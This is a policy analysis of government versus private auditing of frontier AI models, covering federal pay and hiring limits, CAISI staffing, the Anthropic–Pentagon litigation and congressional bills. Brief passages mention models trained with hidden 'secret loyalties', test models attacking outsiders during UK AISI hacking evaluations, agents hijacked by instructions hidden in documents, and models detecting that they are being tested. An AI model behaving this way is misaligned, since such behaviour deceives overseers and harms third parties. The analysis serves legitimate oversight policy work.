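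Supporters of private auditing mostly accept that the government needs some expertise. Brundage and colleagues call a purely private system inadequate and want public authorities to set minimum standards, accredit or supervise auditors, and punish negligent ones. Leicht concedes that evaluators will have blind spots and will need government oversight, but he thinks that overseeing them is "a bit easier" than overseeing the training of frontier models. This seems right, since reviewing an audit usually takes less time than doing one, although the reviewer has to know enough to notice when the auditor has left out a test.

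### Only about five developers

Khan also questions whether a private market is needed. OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI certify private assessors, an approach Khan compares to FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government checks the security of cloud services. FedRAMP uses private assessors because there are too many services for officials to assess. Khan argues that the government could assess the roughly five frontier developers itself. This could be faster than building a new industry, and the assessors would be more independent because the companies they assessed would not be paying them.

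Because there are so few developers, private auditors would find it harder to stay independent than Khan spells out. If three audit firms shared five clients, each would have one or two, and losing a client could take away half or all of a firm's audit income. Brundage and colleagues, who favour private auditing, also warn against auditors that get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Competition would not reduce the pressure to keep clients, but public funding or having a regulator assign auditors would.

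It is less clear that the government would be faster. METR and Apollo, which are private, already test frontier models, though Leicht admits that private evaluators are "not quite an ecosystem yet". He thinks METR is the closest to being able to do the whole job, but that the government should not rely on one organisation. The government already has CAISI, which has a small staff. Government and private auditors would need to recruit from the same few specialists.

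Counting developers also understates the work, because each one releases several models and uses others internally. Khan accepts that the volume could grow and calls a hybrid arrangement reasonable. Khan mainly demands that OpenAI justify its preference for private assessors. That is fair, because the usual justification, that there are too many assessments for officials to handle, does not yet apply.

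### The case for private evaluators

Leicht wrote *Send Them In* after a few weeks of alarming incidents and rapid progress in AI that officials had struggled to follow. He worries that the government will keep falling behind and then overreact, perhaps by imposing export controls or sending in the National Security Agency. He wants it to send private evaluators into the companies instead, to investigate incidents and monitor safety continuously. He gives four reasons for preferring them to officials.

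The first is expertise. Leicht thinks the US government lacks the people for this work, and that CAISI has many talented staff but is caught up in the politics of the Commerce Department. Private organisations can hire and grow quickly. This may well be true of Washington in September 2026, but UK AISI's record shows that a government can do the work.

Private evaluators are also outside the rivalry between agencies. They can build relationships with the White House, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, then work for whichever ends up in charge. This is probably Leicht's best argument for acting immediately, because the government would not first have to settle who runs AI policy. This argument would matter less if Congress gave one agency a clear mandate and a secure budget.

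Leicht's third reason is that evaluators already know the developers' staff and how they talk to one another. He expects that if officials joined a safety team's Slack channel, "the channel would go quiet." He recognises that the same familiarity could make evaluators reluctant to criticise their hosts, but thinks this danger will shrink once the government requires access, because evaluators will no longer need to stay on good terms with a company to get back in. That is plausible, but employees may also speak less freely to an evaluator imposed by the government, so evaluators could gain independence but lose some of the rapport that made them attractive.

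Finally, Leicht considers continuous oversight too intrusive for the government to do directly. He compares officials working inside AI companies to the Chinese Communist Party's presence in Chinese industry, and wants a layer of separation between the government's chain of command and the people with deep access. But in the quickest version of his plan, which needs no new law, a White House official would phone a company's chief executive and tell him to let the evaluators in. The evaluators could then do little beyond what the government asked. They could refuse an improper request more easily than a civil servant, but those hoping for more government work would have a reason to comply.

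Brundage and colleagues put more weight on agility. Frontier models change quickly, and auditing them takes specialised skills and long access to confidential material. They argue that most governments struggle to build and keep that expertise, or to adapt as fast as private companies. The limited evidence on speed does not show a clear gap between government and private auditors. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about as quickly as METR finished its evaluation of GPT-5. Hiring may be a more serious obstacle for the government than the pace of testing.

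Brundage and colleagues also argue that private auditing would prevent power over AI from concentrating in one institution. Governments will already write the rules, enforce them and decide how their armed forces use AI. If they also did all the auditing, one mistaken or compromised authority could affect all of these functions.

### The state as customer, promoter and overseer

The US executive branch has its own interests in the companies it would audit. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, lists several. Federal agencies buy the companies' models, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, licenses exports of AI chips and promotes American business. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce antitrust law, and security authorisations determine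 which products agencies may buy.

These roles give an auditor different incentives. A customer wants products that work, so it has good reason to look for hidden flaws. A promoter may not want a bad report to delay a leading American product or help a Chinese competitor. An administration angry with a company may welcome a bad report whether or not the company deserves it.

The Foundation for American Innovation is most concerned about "secret loyalties", where someone has trained a model to advance a particular person's or group's interests without telling its users. Government testers would be keen to find a loyalty to the developer or a foreign state, but they would have much less reason to look for one to the president they serve. Companies that depend on an administration for contracts and licences can guess what it would like, so it would not need to threaten them.

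The foundation does not give an example of an administration planting such a loyalty in a model. The closest precedent it offers is the Biden administration's pressure on social media platforms to remove posts it considered misinformation. Two lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them in *Murthy v. Missouri* because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

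The foundation wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. Its staff would still be public employees, so the foundation is objecting to auditors who work for the president, not to public auditors in general. Licensing private auditors would not remove the problem. If the Commerce Department could revoke an auditor's licence, the auditor would have a reason to please the department.

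### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 showed how far the government could go against a developer that refused its terms. Anthropic had won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

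On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with it.

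Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. The California court ruled in August, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, followed with *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Supply-chain law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
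| Government action | The ban across federal agencies, the ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, and a designation under § 3252 | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
| The government's reason for acting, as the court saw it | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |

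The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the courts applied different laws. The California court applied a narrower one, aimed at adversaries who might sabotage government systems. *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, an account by 杨 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the D.C. Circuit did not dispute that Anthropic lacked a bad motive but held that the statute it was applying did not require one. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but do not let it stop those contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

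The courts differed sharply over the government's motive and how much Claude's refusals mattered. The D.C. Circuit's majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The California court described a 2025 case in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic handled the problem. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing (Whitford, 2026).

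The case is still open because Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to the request because the court had overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

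The Pentagon did not base its designation on an audit. The California court found that the Pentagon's entire justification was in a four-page memorandum, and that by August the Pentagon was relying mainly on a loss of trust. The case is therefore not evidence that government testers distort their findings. But it gives developers a reason to be careful about what they tell a government auditor, since officials may use their buying power against a company that disagrees with them about safety. Developers would have much the same worry about a private auditor that sent its reports to those officials.

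Earlier checks by the Pentagon's staff did not protect Anthropic either. They had vetted the company for 18 months before granting its security clearance, and the Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain risk from it before March 2026. This suggests that careful work by public employees may have little influence once their political leaders have made up their minds, although the vetting was not an audit of Claude.

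Technical experts could still have helped. The Pentagon's original case relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it, and the government backed away from this claim only during the lawsuit. An auditor could have checked it beforehand and measured how often Claude refused military tasks. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao described AI as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Good testing would have made Claude somewhat less opaque, but it could not have settled the main dispute, which was whether the company or the Pentagon should decide if Claude may control autonomous weapons.

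### Employing experts and performing audits

The government needs some experts of its own under every arrangement, to write the standards, recognise poor audits and advise the official who decides whether to halt a release. Even the strongest supporters of private auditing accept this. The Anthropic case adds another reason, since a government that buys AI needs people who can check its suspicions about a supplier.

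Those experts would have to do some testing themselves. If they only read reports about AI models, they would probably fall behind, as FAA staff did with Boeing's MCAS software. They could stay current by repeating a sample of private auditors' tests and running a few of their own, which would take far fewer people than auditing every developer.

The case for having public employees perform the audits also depends on the government hiring enough specialists to cover every frontier developer, giving them a legal right to access, and protecting them from colleagues who buy from a developer, promote it or are in a dispute with it. The United States has not yet done any of these things.

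The case for state auditors is most convincing for tests that depend on weapons secrets, because a private auditor would need clearances that could take more than a year to get, and a leak could be disastrous. It is much less convincing for reviews of a developer's governance. A private auditor whom the developer neither chose nor paid could be just as independent as a state one, and employees might be more willing to talk to an auditor whose notes did not go straight to a government that also buys the company's products.

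## How federal hiring and pay rules limit in-house auditing

A US agency that wanted its own AI auditors would have to recruit people whom developers pay far more, under rules written for the whole civil service. Rules on security clearances, citizenship and shareholdings also reduce the number of eligible candidates. By autumn 2026, CAISSI was not hiring any of those who remained.

### What the government can pay

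Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades and ten steps in each grade. They also receive a local supplement, which is 33.94% in the Washington area, but the law caps the combined salary. The cap for 2026 is $197,200, according to *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (Kupor, 2025), written by the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency. The top step in Washington would otherwise pay about $220,000. Because of the cap, everyone there from the sixth step of the top grade upwards earns the same, so an agency cannot use salary steps to reward its most experienced specialists.

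NIST, CAISI's parent, has its own pay system with five broad bands. It can place a strong candidate anywhere in a band and raise pay for good performance. CAISI has advertised technical jobs in two of these bands. According to NIST's 2026 pay chart, pay in Washington starts at $121,785 in the lower band and $169,279 in the higher one. Both bands have a ceiling of $197,200, which only supervisors can reach in the lower band. The system therefore gives NIST more freedom to set pay, but only up to that ceiling.

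An agency can pay more by creating a senior scientific post, which pays up to $228,000 if OPM has certified the agency's system for appraising such staff, and up to $209,600 otherwise. It can also pay bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval, as Mahmood (2026) explains in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the Trump administration. An auditor at the salary ceiling with a 25% bonus would earn $246,500. A larger bonus would add little, because salary and bonuses together normally cannot exceed $253,100. For senior scientists in a certified system, the limit is $292,300, the vice president's salary. OPM can also grant "critical position pay", which Mahmood says could raise pay for some AI jobs above the usual maximum.

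| Employer and job | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| NIST, lower of the two bands, Washington, 2026 | $121,785–$187,093 for non-supervisors |
| NIST, higher of the two bands, Washington, 2026 | $169,279–$197,200 |
| Federal senior scientific post, 2026 | $151,661–$228,000 |
| UK AISI, technical staff, 2025 adverts | £65,000–£145,000 (about $85,000–$190,000) |
| METR, researchers, 2025 adverts | Roughly $250,000–$450,000 |
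| AI companies, median software engineer | Over $500,000 |

Mahmood takes the last figure from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay reports from employees. That figure includes shares, which can lose value, while the federal figures leave out a pension and other benefits. But the gap is too large for benefits to close, and the most sought-after researchers earn many times the median.

UK AISI has built a far larger team than CAISI, although its advertised salaries were no higher than NIST's. Salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco, but it still has to compete for staff with London-based Google DeepMind. UK AISI's success suggests that a government can recruit able testers for much less than a developer would pay, at least if it also offers interesting work and enough computing power to do it.

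US federal pay may fall further behind private-sector pay. Federal employees got a 1% raise in 2026. In August President Trump proposed no raise for most of them in 2027 and told the House Speaker that this would not hurt recruitment (Wagner 2026, *Trump formally proposes pay freeze for most federal workers*). James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from northern Virginia, planned to push for a raise during the spending talks after the midterm elections (Wagner 2026, *Walkinshaw to push for federal pay raise in lame duck spending talks*). A raise of a few percent would matter to current staff but would do little to attract someone who earns $500,000.

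### Applying for a job at CAISI

Ordinary federal hiring requires an agency to rate and rank applicants by fixed procedures. Where candidates are scarce, OPM can grant direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip much of this process. Mahmood notes that OPM has done so for technical AI jobs through 2028. CAISI used this authority to recruit agent security researchers at NIST, citing a "severe shortage of candidates" in its advert and telling applicants that the agency would not rank them or give veterans preference.

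Agencies using direct hire must still use the government's job categories, which fit AI auditing poorly. In December 2025 NIST (2025) advertised for an AI research scientist under the category "IT Specialist", at $120,579 to $195,200. Applicants for the agent security job had to show competence in "customer service", because the government requires it of every IT specialist, and could not use a degree to qualify. NIST's advert for a cyber expert, by contrast, required a degree in computer science, or one with enough mathematics, statistics and computing, so a self-taught hacker with ten years' experience of breaking into networks would not have qualified.

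Both adverts offered appointments that NIST could extend for up to four years, and warned that new staff might have to serve a one-year trial. The job ends after the trial unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". An auditor in a trial year therefore lacks some of the independence that a secure public salary is supposed to bring.

### Three special routes

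Agencies can also bring in outsiders without ordinary hiring. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examines the three routes it considers most useful in an AI emergency, such as the theft of a model's weights. It covers bringing in experts for days or weeks and explicitly excludes permanent staffing, so some of the weaknesses it finds would matter less to an audit office and others would matter more.

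| | Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment | Expert or consultant appointment | Schedule A appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can an agency bring in? | Staff of universities, non-profits and some other bodies | Anyone | Usually anyone, depending on the category |
| Who pays? | The agency, the home employer or both | The agency, unless the expert waives pay | The agency |
| Main restriction | No one from a for-profit company | No work that regular staff do | No cost-sharing; some categories are very short |
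| Time to hire | Usually three to six months, sometimes a year | Can be quick, but needs an internal review | Weeks or months |

Under an **IPA assignment**, a university or non-profit lends an employee to an agency for up to two years, with one possible extension of up to two more. The two sides negotiate who pays, so the home employer or a charity could cover a salary far above the federal ceiling. METR's staff would probably be eligible. For-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, are excluded. LawAI sees this as the route's biggest drawback, because in an emergency the people who built a model may understand it best. The exclusion is helpful for routine audits, because few people would trust an audit of OpenAI by someone on loan from Anthropic, or the reverse.

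An employer that lends staff to the government can end the loan at any time, and borrowed staff cannot supervise federal employees. LawAI adds that, after leaving, borrowed staff face the same restrictions as former federal employees, including on advising their home institution about work they did for the government. An evaluator from METR who spent a year auditing a developer for CAISSI might afterwards have to avoid some of METR's work on that developer. METR has few staff to spare, so it might well refuse to lend any.

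**Expert and consultant appointments** do not restrict where people come from, but regulations forbid appointees from doing the work of an agency's regular employees or covering staff shortages. This seriously limits their use for auditing because CAISI already employs people to test models. It could hire a consultant to advise on a new kind of test but would struggle to justify hiring ten to run the usual ones.

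The pay is also lower. An expert can earn at most $164,301 a year in 2026, or $629.84 a day, according to NIST's *2026 expert and consultant daily wages*. NIST suggests starting at the bottom step of the relevant grade, so an expert at the top grade normally earns $126,384, though managers can justify more by citing the person's private-sector salary. Experts may also waive their government pay and keep a salary from their usual employer. This saves the agency money, but if that employer is a developer, a developer is again paying the public auditor.

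Under **Schedule A**, OPM lets agencies fill certain categories of jobs without competitive examinations. One category covers any "critical hiring need" but allows only 30 days' work, with a single 30-day extension. An auditor hired this way could complete one six-week audit a year. Another category lets university faculty work up to 130 days a year, and a third, for fellowships and exchanges with industry, allows up to four years. OPM can add categories without asking Congress, so it could create one for AI auditors. But the agency would have to pay the full salary, and the General Schedule ceiling would generally apply.

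According to LawAI's summary, even these faster routes "routinely require three to six months". The evidence is firmest for IPA assignments, where the figure comes from the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce. For Schedule A, LawAI's own comparison gives weeks or months. A delay of several months would be disastrous in an emergency but mostly a nuisance for a permanent audit office. Even so, an office that began recruiting when a developer announced a model would still be hiring when the model went on sale.

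CAISI has also tried to draw on outsiders without employing them. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits. The government can also avoid federal pay limits through contracts or federally funded research and development centres, which are privately run but work for the government long term.

### Clearances, citizenship and shares

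An auditor who needs classified information must have a security clearance. LawAI reports that a Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Past drug use can disqualify an applicant at one agency but not at another. An agency can sometimes grant an interim clearance so that work can begin, but some agencies restrict the work so heavily that the clearance is of little use.

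In its cyber advert, CAISI dealt with the delay by requiring applicants to hold a current Top Secret clearance. The requirement favours people from the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and their contractors, and excludes most people who learned about frontier models by working at a developer. CAISI's agent security advert had no such requirement. An audit office could also limit clearances to staff who test models for weapons capabilities and the most sensitive cyber capabilities.

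The citizenship rule is broader because it applies to every CAISSI employee, whether or not the job involves classified work, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. LawAI cites a White House finding that non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. Some have since become citizens, but the rule still excludes a large share of the people with the right training. An agency could relax it for unclassified work more easily than it could speed up clearances, because no investigation would be needed. Developers might object, however, to giving more people access to their models.

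Many AI researchers own shares in their employers or have a right to receive them later. Federal criminal law bars federal employees from taking part in matters that would directly and predictably affect their finances. A former OpenAI researcher who kept OpenAI shares therefore could not audit OpenAI, and might not be able to audit its competitors, since a damaging report on one company can help another. LawAI points out that even shares an employee has not yet fully earned can create a conflict.

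Selling the shares solves the problem, but can cost a researcher more than several years of federal pay if the company's value keeps rising. Researchers may also get nothing for shares they give up before earning them. Mahmood lists divestment among the main reasons experts hesitate to join the government. An audit office would probably still need to require it, because an auditor with a large stake in a developer has the kind of conflict that public employment is meant to avoid. Waiving the requirement would defeat its purpose, but Congress could compensate people for the loss.

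Limits on later employment are fairly mild. Former employees may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part. People with basic pay of $197,220 or more also face a one-year ban on lobbying their old agency. That ban would not cover an auditor on the ordinary pay scale but would cover one in a well-paid senior scientific post, so paying auditors more can bring extra restrictions. Neither rule generally stops an auditor from going straight to work for a developer, provided that somebody else deals with the government. Khan's proposal for waiting periods would go much further and would make recruitment harder.

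The rules can still deter people because their scope is unclear. LawAI cites the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose lawyers tell staff that if they work substantially on a matter for the government, they will not be able to work on the same matter when they return to the university.

### The cuts of 2025

Job security used to compensate federal employees for lower pay, but the Trump administration made it less credible in 2025. It froze most civilian hiring from January to October, encouraged employees to resign and dismissed many who were still on probation, including dozens at NIST in the spring. Roughly 300,000 people left the federal workforce that year.

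New programmes were especially exposed because most of their staff were recent hires. The AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, was little more than a year old. LawAI expected that the drive to shrink the federal workforce would make permanent hiring of AI security experts unlikely for the foreseeable future. A researcher considering a government job now has to weigh a pay cut, the sale of shares and the chance that a new policy will abolish the job.

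### How many auditors, and at what cost

Suppose five frontier developers each release four important models a year, and each release needs eight auditors for six weeks. That comes to 5 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 960 person-weeks a year. If each auditor works 46 weeks a year, the office would need about 21 full-time auditors.

Twenty-one auditors at $200,000 each would cost $4.2 million a year, or 42% of CAISI's regular $10 million appropriation. At $600,000 each, they would cost $12.6 million, more than the whole appropriation. Both rates include benefits and overheads. If those added a third to salaries, $200,000 would cover a salary of $150,000, in the middle of NIST's lower band, and $600,000 would cover one of $450,000. On the same assumption, 21 auditors with salaries at the General Schedule ceiling would cost about $5.5 million a year.

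The estimate is probably low. It leaves out managers, the cost of running the models, and any work on a developer's security or governance between releases. It also assumes that releases are spread evenly through the year. Auditing the three models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on a single day in September 2026 would have taken 24 people, more than the office's entire staff, for the previous six weeks.

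The result also depends heavily on how deep the audits go. At the low end of the estimates that Stein and colleagues collected, ten people would spend a month on each model, and the total would be almost the same as in the example. At the high end, with a hundred people per model, the office would need about 190 full-time auditors for the same 20 releases, which would cost $38 million a year even at $200,000 each. LawAI has numbers of this kind in mind when it calls keeping hundreds of specialists at private-sector salaries "prohibitively expensive". The federal government could easily afford a small audit office, but CAISI could not on its present budget, which also has to cover its other work, including seventeen tasks from the administration's AI Action Plan.

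### Money, pay or recruitment

CAISSI's careers page, last updated on 30 September 2026, says that none of its six teams is hiring, but gives no reason. CAISSI's small budget could explain this, as could the plans, reported two weeks later, to move some of its officials to the White House. In November ABC News reported that CAISSI had no permanent leader. The immediate limit on recruitment is money, or permission to spend it, rather than the pay ceiling, which cannot hold back hiring when there are no vacancies.

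If CAISI started hiring, recruitment would probably become difficult before the pay ceiling made it impossible. The job adverts cite a "severe shortage of candidates", but this is weak evidence that pay is causing a shortage, because an agency must claim a shortage or a critical need to use direct hire. UK AISI recruited well on similar salaries, and CAISI attracted Paul Christiano. Neither case shows that the United States could find a hundred such people, particularly after excluding non-citizens and anyone unwilling to sell shares.

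The pay ceiling matters most for a small number of senior jobs. A young engineer may accept $150,000 for a few years of unusual work. Someone who has led a training run at a frontier developer, and knows where a misleading safety case is likely to be weak, may have to give up millions to take the job. An audit team needs only a few people like this, but may miss important problems without them.

Raising the pay ceiling without raising the budget would achieve little. CAISSI's whole regular appropriation would pay for 16 auditors at $600,000 each and leave almost nothing for computing. A larger budget would help immediately, even under the present ceiling. The American government could reasonably start by increasing the budget, then pay a few senior people more if it still could not fill their jobs.

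### Paying auditors outside the General Schedule

Congress has exempted some regulators from the General Schedule because they compete with a rich industry for staff. The SEC and the main bank regulators set their own pay scales and can pay specialists more than $197,200. Congress gave the SEC this power in 2002, after the agency had spent years losing lawyers and accountants to better-paid jobs. An AI audit office would face similar competition for staff, with a larger pay gap.

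The PCAOB, which inspects company auditors, has even more freedom. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its staff are not government employees and it can match private-sector pay. Its chair used to earn over $650,000 and its other board members over $500,000. It is funded by fees on companies and brokers, so higher salaries do not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. But the SEC, which must approve the PCAOB's budget, sharply cut board members' pay for 2026. A body outside the civil service can still lose funding if its political supervisors oppose it.

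Salaries like these would also attract criticism. Members of Congress earn $174,000 and may not want to explain why a government tester earns three times as much. Funding the salaries through a fee on developers would make them easier to defend, because taxpayers would not be paying. But it would also give developers a reason to lobby for smaller fees and a smaller office.

Mahmood proposes a narrower exemption. Congress would let agency heads or their chief AI officers hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" outside the normal hiring rules and with extra pay. The proposal is modeled on a Pentagon scheme for highly qualified experts that dates from 2003. Twenty is about the number of auditors in the illustrative example, so an agency could staff a small audit office this way or put a few senior people in charge of a larger one. How much the exemption helped would depend largely on how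 high the extra pay could go, since an authority that copied the Pentagon's scheme would include its limits on total pay. Agencies might also use the places for people to help them buy and adopt AI, which is Mahmood's main focus.

### Borrowing people for a few years or a few weeks

OPM announced the US Tech Force in December 2025. Through the program, OPM recruits groups of 1,000 fellows for technical jobs lasting one or two years, and the agencies pay. Mahmood reports more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month. This is good evidence that technical people will consider government work despite the pay, although expressing interest requires no commitment and most of these people are unlikely to be experts in testing frontier models.

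Tech Force could supply CAISSI with engineers to build and run tests, but not the money to employ them, unless Congress adopted Mahmood's suggestion to spend $50 million covering a third of fellows' salaries. Fellows' short terms would also add to Khan's worry about testers who hope to work for a developer next, and departing fellows would take much of their government training with them.

LawAI's most ambitious recommendation is a national AI reserve corps. Experts from companies, universities and non-profits would keep their jobs, get clearances in advance and train together, perhaps twice a year. The government could call them up in an emergency as Special Government Employees, a status for people who serve no more than 130 days a year. They could keep their usual salaries and would face somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules. Mahmood suggests a similar "Tech Force Reserve", starting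 with a $100 million pilot at the Pentagon.

A reserve would be hard to use for routine audits. The 960 person-weeks in the example come to 4,800 working days, which 37 reservists could cover at 130 days each, but their employers would have to spare them for half of every year. The criminal law on financial conflicts still applies to Special Government Employees, so a reservist from Google could not audit Google. Sending that person to audit OpenAI instead would expose OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. For regular audits, the government would have to rely on reservists without ties to developers, which would exclude much of the talent the corps is supposed to reach.

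The corps is better suited to the work LawAI designed it for. Reservists could help investigate a serious incident, or work alongside the permanent staff when several developers release models at once. LawAI compares placing the corps in the White House, NIST, the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security. Some researchers at frontier companies told LawAI they would be less likely to join if Homeland Security ran it. In September 2026 President Trump floated an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, but offered few details of what it would do, according to Graham (2026), *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*.

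### Replacing some auditors with AI agents

AI agents could reduce the number of people needed for an audit. They can write test software, run a hacking exercise hundreds of times and search thousands of transcripts for suspicious behaviour. CAISI already automates some of its cyber tests, and its Frontier Assessment team builds systems for running large evaluations quickly.

If building tests, running them and reading the results takes half of the 960 person-weeks, and agents do four-fifths of that, the remaining work would need about 13 auditors instead of 21. Even if agents did all of the testing, the office would still need ten or eleven people to interview staff, settle disagreements with the developer and decide what the findings mean. The savings could also disappear into more thorough audits, because an office that can run ten times as many tests will find more odd results, and someone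 has to work out which matter.

The companies under audit make the best AI agents. If an office used Claude to examine Claude, the model might overlook its own failings or those of closely related models. Using a competitor's model would help, but the audited company might refuse to give that model access to confidential material. An open-weight model running on government computers would avoid both problems but perform worse. People would also have to supervise the agents closely, as UK AISI learned when models in its hacking tests attacked outsiders.

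Mahmood writes that some agencies have delayed or abandoned plans to use AI agents because they lack clear guidance on security, and that secure computers for running AI are in short supply. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads. This is especially dangerous for an auditor whose documents all come from the company being audited.

AI agents can do the work of a junior engineer more easily than that of someone who can tell when a developer's explanation does not make sense. An audit office that relied on agents would have fewer salaries to pay, but a larger share of its remaining jobs would be senior ones, for which the federal pay ceiling is the biggest obstacle to hiring.

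## Political pressure to bring AI auditing into government

Only Congress can pay for a much larger staff of government auditors, and in 2025 and 2026 some of its members tried to provide the money, the legal powers or both. Meanwhile, the White House took closer control of the government's existing testers. Both could count as bringing AI auditing into government, but they can conflict. For example, a senator may want government scientists to test every frontier model but object to presidential aides deciding which results the public sees.

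### Three proposals for government testing

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the most demanding bill in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers who broke these rules would be fined at least $1 million a day.

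The bill does not require a model to pass any test before release, as a licensing system would. A developer may release a model as long as it takes part in the programme and supplies what the department asks for. If government testers found that a model gave real help with a nerve agent, the developer could still launch it the day after reading their report. Congress would decide later whether to add stricter rules, using a plan that the department would have to deliver within 360 days and update every year.

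The testers would also have to measure the likelihood of a very broad range of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, deception, help with weapons, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market. A laboratory can test whether a model will help an attacker, but it is hard to imagine a pre-release test that would show the model's effect on wages. The department would also have to propose ways to control superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization", which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls perhaps the most controversial clause.

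The bill provides no new money for any of this, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out. The review calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because developers would have to supply information or pay fines, and predicts that it would certainly grow into active regulation. The description is fair, but active regulation is less certain than the review claims, because Congress would have to pass another law first.

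Whether the fine would hurt even the largest companies, as Biometric Update expects, depends on how far it exceeds the minimum. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so a $1 million fine would be less than 4% of one day's revenue. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a bigger weakness. The same article notes that better algorithms can make models more capable without a matching rise in computing, so some high-risk models could fall below the threshold. This may already be happening, since Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that most of the company's 2026 Claude models fell below it. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it.

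Biometric Update also reports an objection from Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who considers testing before release important but insufficient and wants developers to report harmful events afterwards. The bill has no permanent system for such reports. Ho's point has become stronger since 2025, because newer models so often suspect that they are being tested.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, is much milder. It would write CAISI into law as part of NIST, under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), developers would submit models by voluntary agreement, as they do now, and the centre would have no regulatory or enforcement powers.

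The text would also bar federal, state and local authorities from using information that a developer had shared with the centre to regulate the activity concerned. This would encourage developers to be open, but it might also prevent the Commerce Department from restricting a model over a danger that its own testers had found with the developer's help. That would depend on whether test results count as information the developer "provided", which the text leaves unclear.

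Obernolte and Lori Trahan had already released a far more ambitious draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), on 4 June. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and let the agency charge fees to large developers and private auditors, then spend the proceeds without another vote in Congress. CAISI would license the private auditors, review their reports and refer violations to the Attorney General. But developers would still choose whether to let CAISI's own staff test their models. Of the drafts, this one has the biggest budget for government experts, but many of them would supervise private auditors.

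| | AI Risk Evaluation Act | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home of the government testers | Energy Department | NIST, within the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Must developers let them test? | Yes | No | No, but large developers must hire a licensed private auditor |
| Can a bad result block a release? | No | No | No |
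| Money | None | $20 million a year, fiscal years 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal years 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Expires after | Seven years | Five years | Three years |
| Last known status | In a Senate committee since September 2025 | A House committee approved it in June 2026 | Not introduced as a whole by July 2026 |

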